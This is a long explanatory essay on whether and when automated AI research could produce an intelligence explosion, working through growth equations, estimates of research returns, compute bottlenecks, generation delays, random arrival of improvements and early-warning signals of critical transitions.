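For AI research, the harsh score is often the one that matters. Suppose a research project has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. An agent that improves from 95% to 99% on each step goes from almost never finishing the project to finishing more than a third of the time. The company that owns the agent would see a real jump in completed projects. But a forecaster who had been measuring success on single steps could have predicted it, much as Fermi did with his inverse count. In real projects, a mistake doesn't always cause failure, because agents can notice and repair it.

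Later studies found that scoring was only part of the problem. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed the loss smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped or showed no trend. Changing only the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues narrowed the problem somewhat in a 2026 paper, finding that models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they learned from the same data. But companies keep changing their data, and this relationship no longer holds when they do.

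Chance also affects whether a model learns an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add, changing only the random starting values between models of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had practised with. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with most models either learning the general method or clearly failing to. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score. Once the models were big enough to learn the method at all, the share that succeeded generally rose gradually with size. Training only one model of each size, as companies do with their most expensive models, could therefore show a sudden jump at a size determined partly by luck. Forecasts for such abilities should give a probability of success at each size.

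By 2026 the dispute had ended with both sides partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported jumps, because others also appear in continuous measures. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), reliably predicting how performance on tasks changes with scale "remains a challenge".

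### Physical ceilings

Energy also limits AI in a literal sense. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has only one. The disorder that the cell loses has to reappear in its surroundings, as heat of at least *kT* ln 2 per bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 27 degrees Celsius, or 300 kelvin, this is

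1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A B200 chip draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. At Landauer's limit, that much energy could erase about 155 million bits. The chip therefore uses about a million times the minimum energy if an operation has to erase about 150 bits, or about 100,000 times the minimum if it has to erase 1,500.

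Forethought's 2025 estimate that chip technology could improve about a million-fold is based on this limit. With the present type of chip, only about a hundredfold improvement is likely. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might in principle exceed a million-fold. Forethought adds a factor of about 100,000 from building more chips with energy captured on Earth, and a further factor of a billion from capturing all the Sun's output.

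No comparable law supports the trillion-fold estimate for software. Forethought assumes the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10²⁹ operations to train, while a human learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. That gives a factor of 100,000, and the remaining factor of ten million is a very uncertain guess at how far software could surpass the brain. Ord lists several limits that an explosion might reach much sooner. For example, neural networks might reach their best possible performance, or the available training data might lack what a system needs to learn certain skills.

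A distant limit affects how far an intelligence explosion could go but has almost no effect on when it starts. A million-fold improvement is about 20 doublings. If the true limit were a thousand times lower, there would still be room for about ten, and the first few could proceed in much the same way. A limit affects whether the loop becomes self-amplifying only when it is close enough to make research noticeably harder. A limit that close might prevent an explosion altogether, but Landauer's limit is much further away.

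Energy budgets have the same weakness in physics. By early 1939, physicists knew that splitting a uranium atom releases about 200 million electronvolts, some 50 million times as much as burning a carbon atom. This gave them an upper limit on the energy fission could release from a kilogram of uranium, but it didn't help them work out whether a chain reaction was possible or how many layers a pile would need. They had to count neutrons to answer those questions.

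## What do growth equations say about whether and when?

Economists have no unit for discoveries either, but they have spent decades measuring how progress responds to research effort, in fields from farming to computer chips. They describe the relationship with a short equation, and many calculations of how fast an intelligence explosion would go use a version in which AI systems do the research.

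### From human to automated research

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much a company can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let *E* be the amount of research labour. In a theory that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995,

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

The constant *c* sets the pace. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to *A* every year, so the percentage growth rate halves each time *A* doubles.

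With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows whenever β is above zero. Jones suggested that technology kept growing exponentially because the population did too.

Full automation removes the dependence on population. If better software halves the cost of running an automated researcher, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Research labour is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes (with a different constant *c*)

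d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 + *e*), where *e* = λ − β.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through extra labour and divides it by 2^β through harder problems. Growth therefore accelerates if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. It is exponential if *r* is exactly 1 and slows if *r* is below 1. The ratio *r* has the same role as the reproduction number *R* in Burtsev's model.

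The link between better software and more labour is less certain when models become more capable instead of cheaper to run. GovAI assumes that effective labour still rises in proportion to the software improvement, but calls this assumption potentially questionable. The assumption understates the effect of greater ability if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one outstanding one.

### The blow-up date

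If *e* is positive, the equation has a finite-time singularity, and its date is easy to derive. Let *g* be the growth rate, which equals *cA*^*e*. Whenever *A* grows by 1%, *g* grows by *e*%, so *g* changes at the rate *e* × *g*². It follows that 1/*g* falls by *e* months every month. Growth becomes infinite when 1/*g* reaches zero, which takes

*T* = 1/(*eg*).

The doubling time is 0.693/*g*, so it also falls in a straight line. GovAI cites an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. That makes *g* 0.154 per month and 1/*g* about 6.5 months.

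| *e* | Months until growth is ten times as fast | Software improvement by then | Months until blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | ten-billion-fold | 65 |
| 0.39 | 15 | 370-fold | 17 |
| 1 | 5.8 | tenfold | 6.5 |

The date is very sensitive to *e* when *e* is small. If *e* were −0.1 instead of 0.1, there would be no blow-up, and growth would have slowed by half after 65 months. Even with a small positive *e*, software would have to improve enormously before growth accelerated dramatically, and it might well reach its limits first.

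These times are measured from the moment of full automation, so a forecaster needs to know when that moment will come to turn them into calendar dates. The relevant *g* is also the growth rate at that moment, so if partial automation had already doubled it, every time in the table would halve.

GovAI's illustration uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of central estimates for three areas of AI research. These values give *r* = 1.39 and *e* = 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The first nine take about 17 months in total, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now.

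The blow-up date in the table is also about 17 months, by coincidence. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that GovAI's series of doublings would add up to 19 months if it continued forever. This is later than the table's date because GovAI gives the first doubling a full 4.5 months. In the continuous equation, growth accelerates during that doubling too, so it takes only 3.9 months.

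Starting the illustration from today's growth rate is cautious. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a day of one researcher's work takes about 500,000. If AI systems matched top researchers at today's running costs, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Nobody should expect progress to become thousands of times faster overnight, as the equation literally implies, because the equation leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

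Li and colleagues also calculate the effect of assigning some automated researchers to other work, such as safety. Diverting a constant share only postpones the blow-up. With GovAI's numbers, diverting half would move it from 17 months to about 44. To prevent the blow-up and keep software growth exponential, the share has to keep rising, for example to 47% when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

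### Estimating the returns to research

If software quality and research labour have both grown at steady rates, the two exponents must have balanced, so that β times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *E*. Dividing gives

*r* = λ/β = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *E*.

Suppose software doubled in quality every nine months while the number of researchers doubled every twelve. Then *r* would be 12/9, or 1.33.

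In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science and found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which puts *r* above 1. GovAI's numbers come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill (2025) give highly uncertain central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. They used the number of people publishing papers in an area as a stand-in for research labour. This count is too low if neighbouring fields contribute important ideas, and it distorts *r* if those fields grow at a different rate.

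Computing power is a bigger problem because it grew rapidly over the same years, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. Part of the measured progress may therefore be due to chips, in which case *r* would be lower if the supply of chips were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

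The estimate of λ, 1.40, also looks suspicious. It implies that doubling the staff makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. The most likely explanation is that laboratories added chips as well as people. If λ is really 1 and β is proportionally smaller, *r* stays at 1.39 but *e* falls to 0.28, and the blow-up moves from 17 months to 23. Comparing growth rates gives *r*, which determines whether progress accelerates, but the date depends on *e*.

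The date also depends on what *A* measures. The 4.5-month doubling time is an estimate for training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers depends more directly on the cost of running a model. According to figures GovAI cites, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software alone had caused those falls, *A* would have doubled every 3.8 months at the slow end and every 1.2 months at the fast end. With *e* still at 0.39, the blow-up would come after 14 months at the slower rate and 4.5 months at the faster one. Better hardware caused some of the fall, so the true times would be longer.

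### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. People catch the easy fish first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI systems wouldn't help, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

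Ideas do get harder to find, but that doesn't rule out an explosion, because the growth equation already includes this effect as β. Moore's law, which Thorstad also cites, shows that ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. The research effort that sustained it rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which makes *r* about 5. The figure for effort includes equipment as well as people, so the value for labour alone would be lower.

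Thorstad's argument about duration is stronger. High returns at one moment don't show that returns will stay high while software improves by many orders of magnitude, and he thinks anyone who predicts that they will needs strong evidence. GovAI agrees that physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1.

How long returns need to last depends on the claim. Thorstad's target is a machine that exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice, and no measurement of *r* comes close to supporting that. A tenfold acceleration needs much less. With GovAI's numbers, *r* has to hold while software improves about 370-fold, which would take a little over three years at one doubling every 4.5 months. If software has improved at that pace for the past three years, the field has recently sustained about that much improvement without running out of ideas.

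### Tasks that AI cannot do

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to stop an explosion. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general formula. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. With unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

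*L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where *L* is human labour and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. If AI does 90% of the tasks and σ is close to 0, the ceiling is 10*L*, as in Thorstad's example. If σ is 0.5, it is 100*L*. Raising the automated share to 99% raises these ceilings to 100*L* and 10,000*L*.

So a small remainder of human work rules out a singularity but not a very large acceleration. Making AI cheaper can't overcome the limit this work sets, but having AI take over more tasks raises it. Davidson and colleagues (2026), whose work GovAI cites, found that an explosion could in principle happen despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. GovAI notes that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

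### Whether chips are the bottleneck

Researchers also need chips for experiments, and the supply of chips would hardly change during a fast software explosion. Much then depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with another elasticity of substitution, also written σ. If the price of computing falls by 1% relative to wages and firms respond by using 2% more computing per employee, σ is 2. Computing and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like flour and ovens in a bakery, if it is below 1. When they are complements, extra labour alone soon stops helping.

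*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for an explosion in each case. The last column uses GovAI's values for λ and β.

| Computing and labour are | Condition for an explosion | With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ is larger than β | Met |
| In between (σ = 1) | λ times labour's weight in research is larger than β | Met if labour's weight is above 72% |
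| Complements (σ below 1) | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find | Not met |

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would let human researchers produce an explosion without AI. For practical purposes, a σ below 1 rules out an explosion from software alone.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to chip prices. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories had bought so much more of it that σ was estimated at 2.58. On this estimate, computing and labour are clearly substitutes.

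Whitfill and Wu then tried another specification. Experiments on small models may reveal little about the largest ones, so a laboratory may need experiments close to full size. They measured the number of full-size experiments by dividing research computing power by the amount used to train the laboratory's models. The models had grown so quickly that a full-size experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation had become cheaper. With this specification σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

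Data from the same laboratories and years therefore support opposite conclusions. Neither estimate is very solid. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one third of training computing at every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every firm and year, which is a problem for a specification meant to capture their effect. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. But accounting for model size completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first specification were right.

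Better extrapolation from small experiments might loosen the constraint. If a laboratory can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of full size as from a full-size one, it can run a thousand experiments with the same resources. This raises the level of progress but doesn't change the condition for an explosion, unless AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating. GovAI describes the evidence on computing as mixed, which seems fair.

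Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, which limits how much research anyone can do at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that this limit adds a parameter to the standard model. With that parameter, past growth rates are no longer enough to determine whether the loop explodes.

### The time each round takes

In the standard equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately, but in practice a laboratory must first train, test and install the better model. In Forethought's 2026 paper, Toby Ord shows that this delay determines whether a singularity is possible.

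Here *r* always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses the letter for the whole exponent, 1 + *e*, or 1 + λ − β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1. GovAI's estimates give 1.39 for both, but only because β happens to be close to 1. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, the ratio would be 2 and Ord's *r* would be 1.3.

Even without delays, whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the form of the equation. If *A* grows at a rate *f*(*A*), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from its present value to infinity. This integral is finite when *f*(*A*) is *A*^1.39 but infinite when it is *A* × log *A*, in which case growth accelerates for ever without reaching a singularity. Ord thinks such an equation is plausible if, for example, each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers grows.

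Delays matter much more. Suppose each round of improvement adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 1, successive rounds give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a round takes three months, *A* passes three million after 15 months, but it remains finite after any number of rounds. In the corresponding continuous equation, with the same starting rate, *A* would reach infinity after three months.

To get a singularity from separate rounds, infinitely many of them have to fit into a finite time. Ord proves that this happens only if two conditions hold:

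- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains add up to infinity.

Two of Ord's examples show that doing extremely well on one condition can't compensate for failing the other. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after four rounds, or about two months, it has 620 digits. But the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 months and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. After a million rounds, which take more than a year, *A* has risen by about 14. But the round times add up to about 100 months and the gains grow without limit, so *A* becomes infinite at that point.

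Nobody would worry more about the second process than about the first, so whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Li and colleagues reach a matching result for a continuous equation with a fixed delay, *D*. In their model, research labour depends on the software that existed *D* months ago, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the software that exists now. Writing *B* for *A*^β turns the equation into

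d*B*/d*t* = *C* × *B*(*t* − *D*)^*r*.

Over the next *D* months, the right-hand side depends only on past values. These are finite, so *B* grows by a finite amount. The same is true of each later period of *D* months, so any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of *r*. If *r* is above 1, growth is still extremely fast. In the long run, the logarithm of *A* is multiplied by *r* every *D* months. With GovAI's *r* and a three-month delay, the number of digits in *A* would double about every 6.4 months.

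The delay has a large effect long before the question of infinite growth arises. With a three-month delay, GovAI's values and steady growth beforehand, a numerical solution of the delayed equation reaches a tenfold acceleration after about three years instead of 15 months. Software would have to improve roughly a hundred-million-fold by then, rather than 370-fold, which makes Thorstad's doubts about sustained returns more serious. The calculation assumes that no improvement takes effect in less than three months, but real laboratories have quicker loops, such as giving an existing model better tools. Li and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't cover systems with an additional, instantaneous loop.

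Ord doubts that the quick loops alone can keep an explosion going. An agent might rewrite its own tools within seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. AI might shorten all these times considerably, but probably not to zero.

If generation times fall to a minimum, Ord expects progress to start as an exponential at human speed and accelerate as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as *A* approaches its limit. The standard equation might describe the accelerating phase well and still give a meaningless blow-up date.

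This also limits what forecasters can conclude from measurements. Suppose monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If it keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, there will never be a singularity, even though rising growth rates always lead to one in the standard equation. Ord concludes that returns above 1 over some range are evidence for an explosion but can't confirm it, since the outcome depends on what happens outside that range. He suggests governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

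## How far does chance blur the date?

The growth equation gives a single blow-up date for each set of values because it treats progress as continuous. In practice, improvements come one at a time, and nobody knows how long the next one will take. Li and colleagues worked out how much this matters by keeping GovAI's equation but letting improvements arrive at random.

### A sum of shrinking waits

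In the model, each improvement multiplies software quality, *A*, by a fixed factor. Improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to *A*^*e*, where *e* is still λ − β, so better software tends to bring the next improvement sooner. The waits are random in the same way as the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, so having already waited a month doesn't make an improvement more likely to arrive tomorrow. The waits vary widely. If the average is 4.5 months, about one in five is shorter than a month and one in twenty is longer than 13.5 months.

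Suppose each improvement doubles *A*. With GovAI's *e* of 0.39, each wait is then on average 0.763 times as long as the one before. The time until blow-up is the sum of all the waits:

*T* = *w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + …

The first wait averages 4.5 months. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the mean of *T* is

4.5 × (1 + 0.763 + 0.763² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.763) ≈ 19.0 months.

This matches the total of GovAI's series of doublings, and the random model adds the spread around it. For a wait of this kind the standard deviation equals the mean, and the variances of independent waits add up. The variance of *T* is therefore

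4.5² × (1 + 0.582 + 0.582² + …) = 20.25/(1 − 0.582) ≈ 48.5,

which makes the standard deviation about seven months. There is a 5% chance that *T* is below 9.7 months and a 5% chance that it is above 31.9. As before, the clock starts at full automation of AI research.

The first three doublings contribute about 80% of the variance, because the later waits are too short to add much. The result therefore does not depend on growth actually becoming infinite. Nine doublings, enough for a tenfold acceleration, take 17.3 months on average, with a standard deviation that is also about seven months.

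### Many small improvements or a few large ones

The spread depends mainly on the size of the improvements. In the table, every process starts at the same average pace on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Each improvement | First wait, on average | Mean time to blow-up | 5% to 95% range | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost 0 |
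| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

With 1% improvements, long and short waits average out, and the date is almost as definite as in the smooth equation. If improvements are tenfold, the date depends heavily on when the first one arrives. The mean date is later because research can't speed up until then, but a blow-up within a year is also more likely, because the first improvement may come early and is very large. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given starting rate and mean, the date is most predictable when all improvements are the same size. Replacing doublings with a particular mixture of many small improvements and a few huge ones would raise the standard deviation from 37% of the mean to 49%.

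The narrow range for 1% improvements depends on the waits being independent. A shortage of chips or a new law would delay every improvement at once, and shared shocks don't average out. If shared causes could make all the waits up to 20% longer or shorter, they alone could put the mean anywhere from about 13 to 20 months.

Randomness does not change the threshold. In this model, a blow-up is certain if the returns to research, *r*, are above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the sizes of the improvements. This is because the average waits between improvements shrink fast enough to add up to a finite time when *r* is above 1, but never get shorter when *r* is 1 or less, so infinitely many of them would take forever.

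In the model, improvements are never lost and research never stops, so no run of bad luck can end the process. By contrast, even when Fermi's pile was supercritical, most chains that began with a single neutron died out because their neutrons were lost. Real research can also stop, as Engelbart's did when his team lost its funding.

There is no agreed way to count improvements, so the right row of the table is unknown. The history of language models seems to fit the lower rows best. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the innovations it tested were small, with a combined gain of less than tenfold. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes most of that study's 20,000-fold total gain to two changes: the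 move from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

But a large idea doesn't have to produce a sudden jump. In the same experiments, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. Companies therefore got the gain gradually as they bought more chips, but an explosion driven by software alone would not include such purchases. The 20,000-fold figure is also extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs it describes. And Epoch AI suspects that much recent progress came from better data, which may arrive in smaller steps.

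### Why the forecast doesn't sharpen

The uncertainty about the date shrinks as the blow-up approaches, but it stays the same fraction of the time remaining, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter.

After each doubling, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current average wait, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. When doublings take a month on average, the forecast is 4.2 months, with a range of 2.1 to 7.1 months. When they take a week, the forecast and range are the same numbers in weeks. No forecast based on the history of improvements can have a typical error smaller than 37% of the expected time left.

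Because the waits for improvements are memoryless, each month without one moves the forecast date a month later. When the improvement comes, the date moves earlier by the average wait for that improvement, which is 4.5 months for the first doubling. A forecaster who repeatedly delays the date and then suddenly moves it earlier may therefore be forecasting correctly.

This favours plans that depend on the pace of progress rather than the calendar. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. If progress comes in doublings, it has to start while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. GovAI's illustration begins at 4.5 months, so the government would have to start before full automation. If progress came in 1% steps, it could wait until the doubling time had fallen to about 3.5 months.

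Real waits do have some memory. A laboratory two months into a three-month training run knows roughly when the next model will be ready. Suppose each doubling required four stages in sequence, each with its own random wait of the same average length. The standard deviation of *T* would halve, to about 3.5 months. The relative uncertainty would still be the same after every doubling, but at 18% instead of 37%, and a forecaster who knew which stage the laboratory had reached could predict the date more accurately. The amount of irreducible uncertainty therefore depends partly on what the forecaster can observe.

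### Not knowing the returns to research

All these ranges assume that the forecaster knows *r*, which nobody does. GovAI's notes give three 90% intervals for *r*, taken from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Li and colleagues used the interval for computer vision, 0.727 to 2.094, and fitted a bell curve to the logarithm of *r*, with 5% of the probability beyond each end of the interval. They offer the curve as an illustration, not a forecast.

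This curve gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the smooth equation gives a median wait of 17.3 months, but the wait exceeds five years in 15% of these cases and ten years in 7.4%. With *r* fixed at GovAI's 1.39 and improvements that are each the size of a doubling, chance alone produces a wait of more than five years in only about one case in 7,000.

Values of *r* just above 1 cause the long delays. The blow-up date is 1/(*eg*), and *e* equals β(*r* − 1), so the wait grows without limit as *r* approaches 1.

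| *r* | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.001 | 540 years |

These values also make the average wait infinite, even though the wait in every case is finite. For long enough waits, doubling the wait halves the chance of exceeding it. About 3.6% of cases take between ten and twenty years, and they add roughly half a year to the average. About 1.8% take between twenty and forty years. They are half as common but last twice as long, so they also add roughly half a year. The same is true from forty to eighty years and for every doubling after that, so the total grows without limit. A forecaster therefore can't give an expected date but can still give a median.

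The very long waits are an artefact of assuming that *r* never changes. If *r* were 1.01, software would have to improve by a factor of 10⁹⁹ before progress became ten times as fast. Forethought's rough ceiling for software is a trillion-fold improvement. A tenfold acceleration within that ceiling requires an *r* of at least about 1.08, which has a 66% chance under the curve used by Li and colleagues. If the returns stay constant up to the ceiling, a tenfold acceleration comes within about six years of full automation or not at all, so most of the "late explosions" in the tail would never happen.

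The choice of interval matters as well. Repeating the calculation with GovAI's other two intervals, and keeping β at 1.01, gives quite different results.

| Area of research | 90% interval for *r* | Chance that *r* is above 1 | Median wait if it is | Chance of more than five years if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73–2.09 | 74% | 17 months | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38–2.71 | 51% | 13 months | 13% |
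| Language models | 1.07–3.21 | 97% | 7 months | 3% |

All three rows, including the one for language models, rest on imperfect counts of published papers. Ho and Whitfill also considered a fixed supply of chips, which the random-arrival model leaves out. They estimated that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing. In the case that Whitfill and Wu place between substitutes and complements, *r* would then have to exceed 3 instead of 1 for an explosion to occur. The chance of an explosion would fall from 74% to less than 1% with the computer-vision interval, and from 97% to about 7% with the language-model one. The assumption about chips therefore changes the answer more than all the randomness in the arrival of ideas does.

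### What research could narrow

Measuring *r* exactly would remove the long tail, but the ranges for known parameters would remain. With doubling-sized improvements, the forecast would still run from 9.7 to 31.9 months. Research might also establish how large improvements typically are. That would show which range applies but would not narrow it.

The rate of efficiency progress, meaning how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance, is probably the most valuable thing to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines six uncertain quantities in 200,000 random draws. An explosion requires AI systems to take over research tasks and become efficient, both quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, while in 37% only the efficiency condition fails. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about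 whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for the other five quantities together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so it is not a probability of an explosion.

The same measurement would also help predict the date. Epoch AI guesses that software reduces the computing power needed for training about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If *e* stays at 0.39, the smooth equation puts the blow-up at 8 months for the fastest pace in that interval and 44 months for the slowest. But *e* would probably change too, since faster progress from the same research effort also implies a higher *r*.

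Some of this evidence already exists inside companies. GovAI wants them to report how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers, which would help separate the effects of labour and chips. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They don't expect these experiments to settle the question, partly because testing whether a discovery works at full scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model.

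*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about the near term. It argues that systems which can't yet do all of AI research will run into diminishing returns, even if systems that can do all of it don't. Experiments on the earlier systems could then give an *r* below 1 shortly before full automation raised it above 1.

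## Would there be warning signs?

If a government can't find out the returns to research in time, a warning might still be enough. Ecologists and climate scientists similarly can seldom calculate the thresholds for lakes, fisheries and ocean currents, so they look for early-warning signals, which are measurable changes in behaviour that tend to come before a sudden transition. The best-known signals come from the theory of critical slowing down.

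### Slower recovery

A marble in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. If the bowl gradually flattens, the marble rolls further and takes longer to return well before the bowl is flat enough for it to roll away.

Let *y* be a system's distance from its normal state, and suppose that it recovers at a rate *m*, so that d*y*/d*t* = −*my*. After one month, a fraction *a* = e^(−*m*) of any disturbance remains. If a new random disturbance with variance *s*² also arrives each month, then

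*y*(next month) = *a* × *y*(this month) + disturbance.

The new disturbance has nothing to do with the old state, so the correlation between one month's reading and the next, called the autocorrelation, is simply *a*. The variance *V* of the readings follows from adding the two independent parts. In the long run it stays the same from month to month, so *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², which gives

*V* = *s*²/(1 − *a*²).

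At a tipping point *m* falls to zero. The autocorrelation then approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

| Recovery rate per month (*m*) | Autocorrelation (*a*) | Variance, if *s*² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 |

An observer can measure both quantities without knowing where the threshold is or what causes it. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed experiments that had confirmed the slowing in lasers and nerve cells. It also described a study of eight abrupt climate shifts in which autocorrelation rose before every one, including the shift about 34 million years ago when a long tropical period ended and ice covered Antarctica. Scheffer and colleagues still thought the moment of a transition would remain hard to predict, because a chance disturbance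 often tips a system before it reaches the threshold.

### False alarms and silent collapses

Slowing down gives a warning only if the system approaches its threshold gradually. It gives no warning of a change caused by a sudden outside shock, or by a rare run of bad luck in a stable system.

Chance can also produce false warning signs. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a minimum size. They held conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards a tipping point, but it sometimes died out by chance. In many of the 266 collapses they examined, variance and autocorrelation rose strongly just beforehand. To cross the threshold by chance, a population must suffer an unusual string of losses, which looks much like slow recovery.

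This casts doubt on historical evidence, because researchers choose cases in which a collapse happened. The eight climate shifts are open to this objection, although it doesn't prove that their signals were false. Researchers can address it by also testing a signal on systems that didn't collapse. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* did this for financial markets and found that variability had risen before every known crash, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed. It found no sign of slower recovery.

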